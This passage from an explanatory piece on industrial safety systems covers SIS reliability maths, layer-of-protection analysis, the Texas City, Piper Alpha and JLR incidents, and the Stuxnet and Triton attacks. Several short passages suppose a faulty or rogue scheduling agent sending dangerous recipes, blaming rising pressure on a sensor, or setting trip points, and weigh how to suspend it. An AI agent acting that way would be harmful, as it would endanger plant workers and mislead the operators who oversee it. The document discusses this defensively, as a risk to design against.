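Of every 100 dangerous failures in a channel, 95 affect only that channel, and the other channel can still stop the feed. The remaining five disable both. Adding the second channel still reduces the PFD from 0.0088 to 0.0005, but shared causes account for over 80% of what remains. A third identical channel would reduce it only to about 0.0004, and even ten channels would not reduce it noticeably further.

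Choosing a value for β is harder than applying it. In a petroleum research project, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues used operating experience to derive values and checklists for different kinds of equipment, published in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2015). A plant can reduce the effect of shared causes by staggering its tests. If technicians test one channel every January and the other every July, and check both whenever they find a fault that could be shared, such faults stay hidden for about three months on average instead of six.

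A second system often helps more if it uses different equipment from the first. The guidance describes an SIS with a PFD of 0.000305, which reduces risk by a factor of about 3,300. According to the guidance, two of these would not reduce risk by a factor of ten million, because similar technology, the same specification, the same maintenance errors or a lightning strike could defeat both. The guidance suggests adding a much simpler system with one switch, a relay and one final element. That system reduces risk by a factor of only about 130, so the theoretical total is about 430,000, which shared causes lower somewhat.

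The added system must also act in time. The guidance warns against pairing a pressure trip with a liquid-level trip to protect against overpressure, because the vessel might exceed its pressure limit before the level sensor detects anything.

### Multiplying the layers

Engineers combine the SIS with the plant's other protections in a layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA). CENELEC's *EN 61511-3* (2017), the European edition of the standard's third part, includes it among several methods for deciding what integrity level a function needs. The analyst estimates how often a dangerous sequence begins and multiplies by the probability that each layer fails to stop it. For the reactor, the sequence begins when the cooling control fails:

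| Event | Probability or rate | Running total per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooling control fails | 0.1 a year | 0.1 |
| Operator fails to answer the alarm at 7 bar | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| SIS fails to stop the feed at 8 bar | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Relief valve fails to open at 10 bar | 0.01 | 0.000001 |

The result is 10⁻⁶ a year, or once in a million years, for this sequence on this reactor. At a site with 500 such sequences, one would get past all the layers every 2,000 years on average. The company adds or strengthens layers if the result exceeds the risk it will accept.

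The figure of 0.1 for the cooling control is close to the best that the 2003 edition allows. That edition does not let analysts assume a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about once in eleven years, for an ordinary control system. When such a system serves as a protection layer, its claimed risk reduction must be less than 10. The second edition, IEC (2017), expanded the rules on using ordinary control for protection. According to CENELEC's *CLC IEC/TR 61511-4* (2020), it also introduced requirements for plants that claim a total risk reduction above 10,000 from instrumented safeguards.

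Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011), from a US consultancy, requires each layer to be independent of the initiating event and the other layers, capable of doing its job, maintained, and validated to have the claimed probability of failure. An analyst therefore cannot count the cooling controller as a layer of protection against its own failure.

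A single shared part can make this calculation wrong. Suppose the operator's alarm and the SIS use the same pressure transmitter, which accounts for 0.004 of the SIS's PFD of 0.0088. Multiplying the alarm layer's PFD of 0.1 by 0.0088 gives about nine joint failures in 10,000 demands. But when the transmitter fails, the alarm stays silent and the trip does not act, so both layers fail about 45 times in 10,000, leaving the vessel in danger five times as often as the analysis predicted.

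The relief valve is less likely to share such a fault because it has no software or network connection. A spring holds a disc shut until the pressure pushes it open. The valve can still stick or clog, and it has to be large enough for the reaction.

### How much credit the operator deserves

The operator's 0.1 means that nine times out of ten, a person notices the alarm, works out what is wrong and corrects it before the SIS has to act. Analysts should give this credit only if the alarm is independent of the initial fault and the operator has enough time to respond and has practised a written procedure.

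Process Improvement Institute's *Human IPLs and HEP IPLs* (2026) applies these conditions to a plant that draws liquid from several storage spheres. The hazard begins when an operator watching the level fails to switch away from a sphere running low. The ordinary low-level alarm gets no credit, even though staff inspect it every year, because the level indication is part of the cause. An alarm from the SIS's own transmitters might count, since the operator would have more than 60 minutes to switch. The analysis adds that the response should be in a troubleshooting guide.

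Time is often the hardest condition to meet. If the reactor's pressure rises by 0.05 bar a minute, it takes 20 minutes to climb the 1 bar from the alarm to the trip. Suppose the operator needs 3 minutes to notice the alarm, 5 to find the cause and 4 to start a spare cooling pump, and the cooling needs another 5 to take effect. The total is 17 minutes, which leaves 3 to spare. If the pressure rose twice as fast, the operator would have only 10 minutes, and the response could not be counted as a safeguard.

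The evidence for the 0.1 failure probability is weaker than its constant use suggests. The figure seems to be mostly a convention, supported by task analysis, and companies apply it very differently. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some gave alarms no credit, while others allowed a risk reduction factor of up to 100. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool for checking whether 0.1 is justified in a particular case. The tool estimates decision and action times and weighs the conditions that affect performance. Logerot (2022), in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What*, questions whether plants do enough to ensure the 90% success rate they claim.

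One argument for 0.1 doesn't depend on how well operators perform. If the alarm runs through the ordinary control system, the plant can't claim much better than 0.1, because the credit it can take for that system is limited.

A plant could try to measure how often operators miss alarms by running unannounced drills. To be 95% confident that they miss fewer than one alarm in ten, it would need 29 successful drills in a row, because operators who miss one in ten have about a 5% chance of passing all 29 (0.9²⁹). Showing that they miss fewer than one in a hundred would take about 300. Drills on a quiet afternoon also reveal little about how operators respond during an alarm flood, when hundreds of alarms may sound within minutes.

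Software agents could weaken this layer because operators who rely on an agent to summarise alarms and suggest causes may repeat its mistakes. If an agent sent a bad recipe and then attributed the rising pressure to a faulty sensor, it would both cause the initiating event and be part of the protection against it, so the analyst should give no credit for the operator's response.

### The price of more trip points

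Any trip can also shut the reactor down when nothing is wrong. Suppose a transmitter fault or a loose wire causes a single-channel trip to do this once in ten years. A plant with 40 such trips would have four false shutdowns a year. Adding a second channel to each trip, so that either channel can stop the feed, would roughly double that number.

Voting reduces this problem. In a two-out-of-three (2oo3) arrangement, the process stops only when at least two of the three channels signal a stop. The table compares the main arrangements for one trip. It assumes a yearly test, 5% of failures shared between channels, one false signal per channel every ten years, and repair of a faulty channel within three days.

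| Arrangement | Channels needed to stop the feed | PFD | False trips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1oo1 | The only one | 0.0088 | 1 in 10 years |
| 1oo2 | Either of two | 0.0005 | 1 in 5 years |
| 2oo2 | Both of two | 0.017 | Fewer than 1 in 100 years |
| 2oo3 | Any two of three | 0.0007 | Fewer than 1 in 100 years |

Two-out-of-three voting gives nearly all the protection of 1oo2 with far fewer false trips, which explains its appeal despite the cost of a third channel. It also lets technicians test one channel while the others continue to protect the reactor. The table slightly overstates its protection, because the simple beta factor assumes that a shared cause disables every channel. A cause that disables two of three channels would defeat 2oo3 voting but leave a 1oo3 system working. SINTEF's *Use of the PDS method for railway applications* describes a correction factor for these differences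 between voting arrangements. Plants can also mix arrangements, for example with 2oo3 voting for the transmitters and two valves in series so that either can stop the flow.

Besides losing production, stopping one unit can endanger another. The 2003 edition therefore requires designers to identify states that are safe individually but create a hazard together. It gives the example of several units overloading a shared flare (a tall burner for waste gas) by releasing gas to it at once.

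Restarting has its own hazards. If the stirrer stopped during the shutdown, some of the second liquid may lie unmixed in the reactor, and switching the stirrer back on could make it all react at once. Some trips also need temporary overrides during start-up. For instance, a trip for low cooling flow would otherwise prevent the pump from starting, because the flow begins at zero. The crew therefore works with fewer protections while the process is changing quickly.

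A crew that has restarted the reactor after many false trips may also be tempted to bypass the shutdown function that caused them. The standard requires the plant to specify a maximum rate of false trips and to monitor their causes. *PDS method* (Lundteigen, 2007) presents a way to calculate both lost production and loss of safety, so that designers can consider them before adding another shutdown function.

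### Random faults, opponents and the security rules

These calculations assume that equipment fails at random. The 2003 edition distinguishes random hardware failures, whose rates engineers can predict, from systematic failures such as programming errors, which they cannot quantify statistically. The calculations fit an intruder, who can choose which parts fail and when, even less well than they fit a programming error.

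Suppose an intruder has changed the logic solver's program so that it never trips, and then deliberately overheats the reactor. The initiating event is certain and the SIS provides no protection. The operator misses the alarm one time in ten and the relief valve fails one time in a hundred, so one attempt in a thousand over-pressurises the vessel. If the intruder also freezes the operator's display and silences the alarm, the relief valve is the only layer left, and one attempt in a hundred over-pressurises the vessel.

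A rogue agent can invalidate the analysis without attacking anything. If a faulty scheduling agent sent the reactor a dangerous recipe once a month, there would be 12 initiating events a year instead of 0.1. Even if every layer worked as well as before, the result would rise 120-fold, from 10⁻⁶ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ a year. A plant that connects such an agent should therefore redo the analysis, even if the agent cannot reach the SIS.

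The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 added two security requirements. Cusimano and Gale (2018), in *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016*, explain that clause 8.2.4 requires a security risk assessment of the safety instrumented system (SIS) and every device connected to it. The assessment must describe the threats and vulnerabilities, the possible consequences and their likelihood, and any further measures needed. Clause 11.2.12 requires the SIS to be designed with the necessary resilience against those risks. Cusimano and Gale stress that a safety integrity level (SIL) rating does not make a system immune to attack, and they mention Triton, malicious software that targeted an SIS in the Middle East in 2017.

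Their own method starts with a meeting to set the scope of the assessment. The assessors then visit the site and analyse the information they gather, looking for undocumented connections, weak access controls and similar problems. A team of operators, engineers and computer specialists selects a serious consequence from the plant's existing hazard analysis, such as a burst reactor, and works out who could cause it and how. The team can judge likelihoods only relative to each other, because no database gives the frequency of cyber attacks as it would for equipment failures. Multiplying the 10⁻⁶ figure by such a judgement would be misleading.

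Regulators are also moving towards more detailed security rules. Purewal (2017), presenting the approach of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, described the second edition of IEC 61511 as its benchmark for these systems. *Transitioning from OG86 to ISA/IEC 62443* (2026), a paper by the automation supplier Capula, reports that the regulator is now replacing its own cyber guidance with the ISA/IEC 62443 security standards as the benchmark for top-tier major-hazard sites.

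Some older rules already limit what an agent can change. The 2003 edition requires write protection for smart sensors unless a safety review allows otherwise, and an operator interface that prevents changes to the SIS's program. It also rules out artificial intelligence in a programmable logic solver that a plant wants to use at SIL 2 based on past experience.

However, batch plants may need a write path into the SIS that looks harmless. According to the standard, an SIS may use different trip points for different recipes, and the operator interface may select them. A scheduling agent that chooses the recipe may therefore also choose the pressure at which the reactor trips. The standard requires a check that the SIS has received the proper selection, but this would not help if the agent had chosen the wrong recipe and the SIS had received it correctly. A fixed upper limit in the logic solver,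 which no recipe can raise, would still stop the feed.

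## People who could stop the plant: Texas City, Piper Alpha and Jaguar Land Rover

The tower that overflowed at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 had no automatic shutdown for a high liquid level, so only people could stop it from filling. The resulting explosion killed 15 workers and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) draws on 370 interviews and the control system's records. According to the report, at least six people had some chance to stop or postpone the start-up, but none of them knew how much liquid was in the tower.

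### Texas City, hour by hour

The tower was 52 m tall. It separated raffinate, a flammable liquid similar to petrol, into a light part that left the top as vapour and a heavy part that left the bottom through a valve. Liquid was supposed to pool only at the bottom, so the level transmitter covered only 1.5 m of the lowest 2.7 m. One alarm sounded when the transmitter read 72% of its range. A separate switch should have triggered a second alarm at about 78%.

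Operators had already reported that the transmitter was inaccurate, but supervisors postponed the repair until after the start-up because they thought there was too little time. On 22 March, the day supervisor told technicians to stop checking the critical alarms, also for lack of time, and then initialled the checks as complete. He was probably the person best placed to delay the start-up, since he had long experience of the unit and knew that most of the alarms were untested. A formal safety review, which more senior managers had to sign before a start-up, would have given them a chance to delay it too, but the coordinator responsible did not realise that the review applied to this unit.

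The night lead operator began filling the tower at 2:15 a.m. on 23 March, and the first alarm sounded at 3:09. He continued until the transmitter read 99%, although the written procedure called for 50%. By then the tower held about 4 m of liquid, more than the transmitter could measure. He then shut the unit down for the next shift to restart. He knew that the level was above the first alarm but did not notice that the second alarm had failed to sound, and no procedure or training material gave the level at which it should.

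He left an hour early, at 5 a.m. The logbook entry for the day crew was "ISOM: Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with". The day board operator, who ran the unit from a control screen, could not tell from this which steps the night crew had completed.

After a meeting early that morning, the shift director and a second day supervisor believed the start-up would not go ahead, because the storage tanks for the product seemed to be full. They had good reason and the authority to stop it, but nobody told the crew. The experienced supervisor, who had arrived more than an hour late, told them to start.

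The board operator restarted the feed at 9:51. He had shut the outlet at the bottom of the tower because he thought the lead operator had told him not to send the heavy product to storage. The lead operator thought he had said this about the light product. The board operator knew that liquid was going in and that the outlet was shut, but he considered the level reading of 97% normal and believed the tower was safe as long as the reading stayed on the scale.

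For the next three hours, the level reading fell while the tower filled. The transmitter worked by weighing a cylinder that hung in the liquid and seemed lighter as more of it was submerged. Once the liquid covered the cylinder, a further rise didn't change the reading. Warm liquid is less dense and supports the cylinder less, so the reading drifted down as the furnace heated the tower. The board operator expected the level to drop during heating, so the false reading looked right to him.

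Somebody with a calculator could have found the error. Feed came in at about 20,000 barrels a day, or 132,500 litres an hour, and each metre of the tower holds about 11,300 litres. With the outlet shut, the level rises by:

132,500 / 11,300 ≈ 12 m per hour

The last column of this table adds that rise to the 4 m already in the tower.

| Time | Level on the screen | Actual level | Level estimated from the feed |
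| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11:16 a.m. | 2.6 m | 20 m | 21 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 2.6 m | 30 m | 27 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 2.4 m | 43 m | 37 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 2.4 m | 48 m | 41 m |

The estimate is lower than the actual level because the liquid expanded as it warmed. The control system showed a false outflow of 4,100 barrels a day, but even someone who believed that figure would have calculated that the level was rising by more than 9 m an hour. But the inflow and outflow were on different screens, the system didn't compare them, and BP had not trained the operators to compare them.

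The experienced supervisor left at 10:47 for a family emergency. BP's rules required experienced supervision during a start-up, but nobody replaced him. The other supervisor was busy with a neighbouring unit and knew little about this one.

At 12:41 the pressure in the tower rose to 2.3 bar, and the crew probably had their last good opportunity to prevent the overflow. The board operator was worried that no heavy product was leaving, and he discussed it with the lead operator. The crew thought the tower was overheated and took sensible steps for that problem. They vented gas, turned down the furnace and began to open the outlet, but they left the feed running. Liquid started to leave at 12:59. This hot liquid warmed the incoming feed through a heat exchanger, so the liquid in the tower expanded even faster. Shortly after 1 p.m. the absent supervisor phoned to check on progress, and he too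 suggested relieving the pressure.

At 1:14 liquid spilled over the top of the tower into the vapour pipe, and its weight forced open three relief valves. This relieved the pressure on the tower but released about 196,500 litres, most of it into an old drum with a stack open to the air. The drum's high-level alarm did not sound, so the crew still suspected trapped gas. About four minutes later, liquid shot out of the stack. The operators heard about it over the radio and shut off the furnace fuel, five seconds before the vapour exploded at 1:20. They had no time to sound the emergency alarm, and the feed was still running. All 15 people killed were contractors in or near temporary trailers, some of which stood 37 m from the drum.

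### Why the crew carried on

The crew had reason to think that a high level was normal. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board examined the unit's 19 start-ups from April 2000 onwards, including the last one, and found that the level had exceeded the transmitter's range in 15 of them. Managers had not investigated any of the earlier cases. The first alarm was active for a total of more than 50 hours during these start-ups, so it no longer distinguished a dangerous start-up from an ordinary one. Safety analysts usually credit an operator's response with reducing risk, but they could not have relied on it here.

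The operators kept the level high because an empty tower would have cut the flow to the furnace and could have damaged its tubes. They also often controlled the outlet valve by hand, because the level swung widely during start-ups. Automatic control would probably have prevented this accident, even with the faulty transmitter, because it would have opened the outlet when the reading of 97% exceeded the set point of 50%.

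The board operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row, sleeping five to six hours a night. The Board estimated that he had lost 43.5 hours of sleep over that time and concluded that fatigue had probably contributed, although nobody can tell how he would have acted if rested. He was also running three units alone. BP estimated that this took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift when all three were running steadily, and internal reviews had recommended a second board operator for start-ups. Instead, BP had cut the refinery's fixed costs by nearly a quarter in 1999 and merged two board operators' jobs into one.

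### Piper Alpha: the managers on the other platforms

Piper Alpha was a North Sea oil and gas platform operated by the American company Occidental. Its destruction on 6 July 1988 killed 167 men, according to the energy secretary's statement to Parliament on the findings of the public inquiry (Hansard, 1990). Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the inquiry, concluded that the night shift had probably started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its relief valve for maintenance. Gas leaked from where the valve had been and exploded at about 10 p.m.

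Piper's control-room operator pressed the emergency shutdown button soon afterwards, which closed off the platform's own wells. But pipelines connected Piper to other platforms, and two of these, Claymore and Tartan, sent their oil ashore through a line they shared with Piper. While they kept pumping, the pressure in that line could push oil back towards Piper and feed the fire.

Each platform had an offshore installation manager, the most senior person on board. According to a summary by BTW Media, the connected platforms controlled their own production. Piper's manager therefore could not have shut down Claymore even if he had reached a working radio. Claymore's manager could, but he kept pumping for roughly an hour while he tried to find out how serious the fire was and to consult his superiors ashore. Cullen criticised the delay and found that the managers of the linked platforms were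 poorly prepared for an emergency on a neighbouring one.

Cost probably made the decision harder. Shutting down a platform loses production immediately, and restarting can take days. Suppose a shutdown costs £1 million, and continuing to pump has a 5% chance of causing another £100 million of damage next door. The expected damage is £5 million, so the company should stop pumping. But if the fire turns out to be small, the manager has to explain a £1 million loss on his own platform, while any damage he prevents would be on someone else's. Waiting for more information can seem responsible, even as the fire grows.

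A quicker stop would not have saved everyone. According to Loss Prevention Bulletin, the high-pressure gas line from Tartan burst at about 10:20 p.m. and at first released about 3 tonnes of gas a second. Closing a valve on Tartan would have kept more gas from entering the line, but the line was already full, and emptying it would have taken far longer than twenty minutes. A second gas line burst at about 10:50, destroying a rescue boat and killing two of its crew and the six men they had just pulled from the sea. Claymore's gas line burst at about 11:20. Stopping the oil earlier might have weakened the fire that was heating the second and third lines, but it is hard to know by how much.

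On Piper itself, the crew switched the diesel fire pumps to manual during diving work so that a sudden start could not suck a diver into the water intakes. This meant somebody had to get through the fire to start them. The Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that this practice was unique to Piper and had continued despite a recommendation to change it. It also reported that scale would have blocked many of the sprinkler heads even if the pumps had started.

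### Jaguar Land Rover: five weeks without production

When Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), Britain's largest carmaker, discovered a cyberattack at the start of September 2025, it shut down its computer systems early to contain the attack. A car plant can't run for long without the software that orders parts, tracks each vehicle and books deliveries, so production stopped at JLR's plants in Britain and abroad, even though the robots were not dangerous. The first plants began to restart on 8 October, just over five weeks later.

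The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades cyber incidents, estimated the cost to the UK economy at £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion). It also estimated that the incident affected more than 5,000 organisations and that JLR's British plants were losing about £108 million a week. Much of the cost fell on suppliers and dealers, who had no say in the decision. The government guaranteed a loan of up to £1.5 billion to help JLR support its supply chain.

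JLR restarted in stages. In late September, before it resumed making cars, it brought back the systems for paying suppliers, distributing spare parts and registering vehicle sales. On 8 October, staff returned to the engine plant in Wolverhampton, the battery assembly centre near Birmingham, and the shops that press, weld and paint car bodies. Vehicle assembly in Slovakia and at Solihull came next. Restarting everything at once would have been quicker if all the systems were clean, but restarting in stages left any intruder still in one system with fewer others to reach.

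It is uncertain whether the shutdown was worth its cost. The £1.9 billion is an estimate for the whole incident, and some of that loss would have occurred even if JLR had tried to keep running. JLR has not published enough about the attack for outsiders to judge how far the intruders would have got without the shutdown. The shutdown also came too late to protect everything, since JLR later said that the attack had affected some data.

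JLR's decision was easier than Claymore's because one company had authority over every site, the intruders were in its own network, and a half-built car does no harm while production is stopped. Operators of a chemical plant who switched off their systems in the same way might be unable to monitor reactions that were still producing heat.

Of the stops described so far, JLR's would have done the most against a rogue agent on company servers. It would have cut the agent off from many plants at once, whereas an emergency stop button halts a single cell. But the shutdown cost £108 million a week, so managers are unlikely to order one on a vague suspicion that a scheduling agent is misbehaving. They could act earlier at a plant with smaller stops, such as a way to suspend one agent's accounts while production continues on yesterday's schedule.

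### Alarm floods and automation bias

The operators at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, had too many alarms, unlike the crew at Texas City, who had too few working ones. In July 1994, an upset there led to liquid flowing into a distillation tower for several hours while its outlet was shut. The excess eventually reached the flare system, where a pipe broke and the escaping hydrocarbons exploded. The Health and Safety Executive's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists among the causes a control valve that was shut when the control system showed it as open, screens without an overview of the process, too many alarms, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

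Alarm floods happen because the parts of a process affect each other. If a valve sticks shut, the level rises in the vessel before it and falls in the one after it. A pump then loses its supply and trips, temperatures shift, and each of these changes has its own alarm. The American alarm standard ISA-18.2 describes a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator. Suppose an operator needs 30 seconds to read an alarm and decide what to do, and a new one arrives every five seconds. After ten minutes, the operator has dealt with 20 of 120 alarms, and the one that would explain the others may be among the 100 still waiting.

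People under such pressure understandably rely on what the computer seems to have worked out already. Psychologists use the term automation bias for accepting an automatic aid's output without checking it against other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using students in a simulated flight task. All the students had accurate instruments and had been told they were accurate. Some also had a computer aid that usually pointed out events needing a response. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it missed about 41% of such events, compared with 3% for those without it. When it recommended a wrong action that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time. The students were not trained operators, so the numbers may not carry over to a control room.

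The Texas City operators are a less clear example. They trusted a transmitter that was wrong, but the only other direct check on the level was a sight glass that had been too dirty to read for years. Operators have to believe their instruments most of the time, and an intruder who falsifies a display can exploit this. An agent that summarises alarms for operators, as in the reactor example, is closer to the aid in the experiment.

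### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a process can make the operator's remaining work more difficult. Designers leave the operator the tasks they don't understand well enough to automate, and the operator also has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to this arrangement. Nobody can watch a screen attentively for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Operators' skills also fade if they rarely control the process by hand. To take over, an operator needs to know the current state of the process, such as what has just changed and which equipment is near its limit. Operators who control a process continuously learn this as they work, but one who has only been monitoring may have to work it out during an emergency.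 And if a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, or from more information, the person can't check each one in time, which seems especially relevant to software agents.

Later evidence supports the argument with one correction. Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots seldom flew by hand, but their skills in reading the instruments and handling the controls were mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. The Texas City crew got similar tasks wrong.

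Texas City also fits the part about rare, hard cases. The board operator had six years' experience at the controls but had taken part in only four start-ups in the previous five years. Amoco, which owned the refinery before BP, had calculated that incidents were ten times as likely during a start-up as in normal operation. It is less clear that automation had eroded his skills, because BP had never properly taught him to calculate the balance between inflow and outflow.

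Bainbridge's argument suggests that a very reliable automatic system may need more spending on operator training, because its operators will almost never see it fail. It does not show that plants would be safer with less automation, since a tower that needed constant manual control would give operators more chances to make a mistake as well as more practice.

### What helps people stop in time

Alarm management is the usual remedy for alarm floods. Under standards such as ISA-18.2, plants should remove any alarm that doesn't require an operator to act, rank the rest by urgency, and suppress alarms that only repeat a known fault. Plants that do this often report far fewer alarms. The evidence that they also have fewer major accidents is much weaker, partly because such accidents are too rare at any one site to measure a change. Alarm management would not have repaired the failed switch at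 Texas City, although it might have helped operators notice that the switch's alarm had not sounded.

Many companies also have a stop-work policy, which lets any worker halt a job that seems unsafe without being punished. This could help when people see a danger but are afraid to act. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that some Texas City workers feared retaliation for reporting safety problems. But the board operator already had control of the feed and saw no danger, and Claymore's manager already had the authority to stop. There is little research on whether these policies prevent accidents.

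A rule that set the stopping condition in advance would probably have helped more in both cases. If the Texas City procedure had required the operator to stop the feed after 30 minutes without any outflow, the level, rising at 12 m an hour, would have been about 10 m in a tower 52 m tall. He would not have needed to understand what was wrong, but he would have needed to know that the outflow on his screen was false. Similarly, if the platforms had agreed that a mayday from one would stop the pumps on the others, Claymore's manager would not have had to call Aberdeen.

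Simulators let operators practise handling events they seldom meet. BP's Cherry Point refinery and the chemical plant next to the Texas City refinery both reported that simulators improved their staff's knowledge, but nobody has shown how many accidents simulators prevent. Texas City's training department had asked for simulators since 2000 and not received them. After the explosion, the department's head wrote that the refinery could have equipped every unit with several simulators for what the accident would cost. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault they have not thought of. Simulator sessions may therefore be most useful for teaching general habits, such as comparing what goes into a vessel with what comes out.

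Some of the most dependable improvements work without anyone making a decision during the emergency. After Milford Haven, British investigators recommended an automatic device that shuts off a tower's feed before the tower overfills. The Chemical Safety Board recommended moving occupied trailers away from hazardous units. Its anniversary digest describes a Wisconsin refinery that had removed its contractor trailers and later required blast-resistant ones, all before an explosion there in 2018. By 2025, 25 of the Board's 26 Texas City recommendations had been closed successfully, according to AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025).

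Experience alone is less dependable. In December 2005, nine months after the Texas City explosion, BP overfilled another distillation tower during a start-up at its refinery in Whiting, Indiana. The outlet was shut, a newly installed level transmitter had failed, and the pressure gauges that might have revealed the problem were broken. Liquid got into the fuel gas system, and flames shot out of two furnaces.

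## Stuxnet and Triton: malicious software in control and shutdown systems

The level reading at Texas City was wrong by accident, but software can also falsify readings on purpose. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, did this while it damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. In 2017, intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant planted malicious software, which researchers named Triton, in the plant's automatic shutdown system (SIS). People planned both attacks, so neither program was a rogue agent in the sense used here, but they are good evidence of which stop points still work when software inside a plant is malicious.

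### Normal readings at Natanz

A gas centrifuge separates uranium isotopes by spinning uranium gas in a thin tube at about a thousand turns a second. The centrifuges at Natanz ran in connected groups of 164, and industrial controllers set their speeds and worked the valves around them. Stuxnet changed the programs in those controllers. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022), from the US non-profit MITRE, notes that the worm spread indiscriminately but carried out the later stages of its attack only where it found the characteristics of its target. It travelled on removable drives, so it could also reach networks with no outside connection.

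The German control-system specialist Ralph Langner analysed the code in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013). He found that an early version interfered with the valves that protected the centrifuges from excess pressure, while a later one changed the speed of the rotors. In both cases, the operators' screens kept showing normal values.

The operators could shut down a group of centrifuges, but they saw no reason to because their screens showed false numbers. More operators would not have helped much, since they would all have read the same numbers.

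Staff had access to evidence that didn't pass through the controllers. Langner thought they could have heard the rotors change speed if they had taken off their ear protection. According to a 2012 report by David Sanger in the *New York Times*, which relied on unnamed officials, the Iranians eventually shut down whole groups of 164 machines when a few had failed. The report also said they came to distrust their instruments so much that they posted people in the plant to radio back what they saw.

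The damage is uncertain because nobody has published an account from inside the plant. The best-known estimate is in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010), by Albright, Brannan and Walrond of the Institute for Science and International Security. It is based on international inspectors' counts, which suggested that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. The inspectors could not establish why each machine had failed.

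These centrifuges also broke often without sabotage. In a 2011 article for *Wired*, Kim Zetter put normal losses at up to 10% a year, or about 800 machines, and reported later estimates that Iran had replaced between 1,000 and 2,000 over a few months. At the normal rate, about 200 would break in three months. If Stuxnet caused all the other losses, it destroyed about 800 to 1,800 centrifuges, but a bad batch of parts could explain some of them.

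Iran's president admitted only to problems with a limited number of centrifuges. Ivanka Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), doubted that Stuxnet had set the programme back much, since Iran's enrichment capacity grew over the same period. The worm probably broke some hundreds of machines before anyone identified the cause, but it is harder to tell how much this delayed Iran.

### Two shutdowns at a Saudi plant

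A false display deceives operators, but an SIS doesn't rely on them to notice a problem. Triton's designers attacked the SIS itself. The plant used Triconex safety controllers, made by the French company Schneider Electric, on equipment including burners and sulphur recovery units, where a failure could cause an explosion or release toxic hydrogen sulphide. The US indictment does not name the plant. Hart Energy reports that the British government placed it in Saudi Arabia, and E&E News identified it in 2019 as Petro Rabigh, a large refinery and chemical complex on the Red Sea.

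There were two shutdowns, although early public accounts described only one. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises the indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute. The indictment alleges that Triton caused a fault that led the safety systems to begin two automatic emergency shutdowns. These are allegations, but Julian Gutmanis, an Australian security specialist who investigated at the plant, also reported two shutdowns, in June and August 2017.

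| | June 2017 | August 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety controllers affected | 1 | 6 |
| Length of the outage | About a week | About a week |
| What staff saw on their screens | Nothing unusual | Nothing unusual |
| First explanation | Equipment fault | Suspected intrusion |

The sources disagree on some dates. E&E News dates the August shutdown to the 4th, while Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) gives the 7th. According to the indictment, the intruders entered the company's network in May 2017, but Rob Lee of the security firm Dragos believed they had been there since 2014.

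### The key, the firewall and the fault check

Each Triconex controller has a key switch. When the switch is in its normal running position, the controller runs its safety program and should not accept a new one. To change the program, an engineer turns the key to "program", then should turn it back and remove it. A remote intruder cannot turn the key, so the switch should have prevented the attack.

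However, staff had left some controllers in "program" mode while the plant was running. According to E&E News, these were the only ones the intruders could overwrite. Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident* adds that staff had left the controller cabinets unlocked. This made no difference to someone working remotely, but it suggests the plant was careless about physical access in general.

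The switch also had a weakness, because the controller's software reads the key's position and turning the key does not physically disconnect the route for new programs. US government analysts found that Triton, once installed, could accept further changes whatever the key's position. So turning every key back after June would have protected the clean controllers but not one that was already infected. A robot cell's hard-wired emergency stop is stronger in this respect, because no software comes between the button and the relay.

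Gutmanis said the plant had a secure design on paper, with a buffer zone between the business network and the plant network. But the firewall there was badly configured, and the intruders crossed from the business side to an engineering computer connected to the safety controllers. Jeffries and colleagues also fault the plant for not properly separating its safety network from the ordinary control system.

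A fault check inside the controllers stopped the attack. A Triconex controller runs its safety program on three processors and compares them, so that one bad chip cannot disable the safety shutdown. When the altered code failed a validation check, the controller treated this as an internal fault and safely shut down its part of the process. Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* reports that the first shutdown began within minutes of the installation. In August, the new version had hours to copy itself to other controllers before a shutdown began.

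Errors in the malware seem to have caused both shutdowns. E&E News's sources thought the intruders had meant to keep their access and wait for the right moment. Jeffries and colleagues note that researchers have since confirmed the malware's capability in test environments, so a version without the errors might have stayed in place unnoticed.

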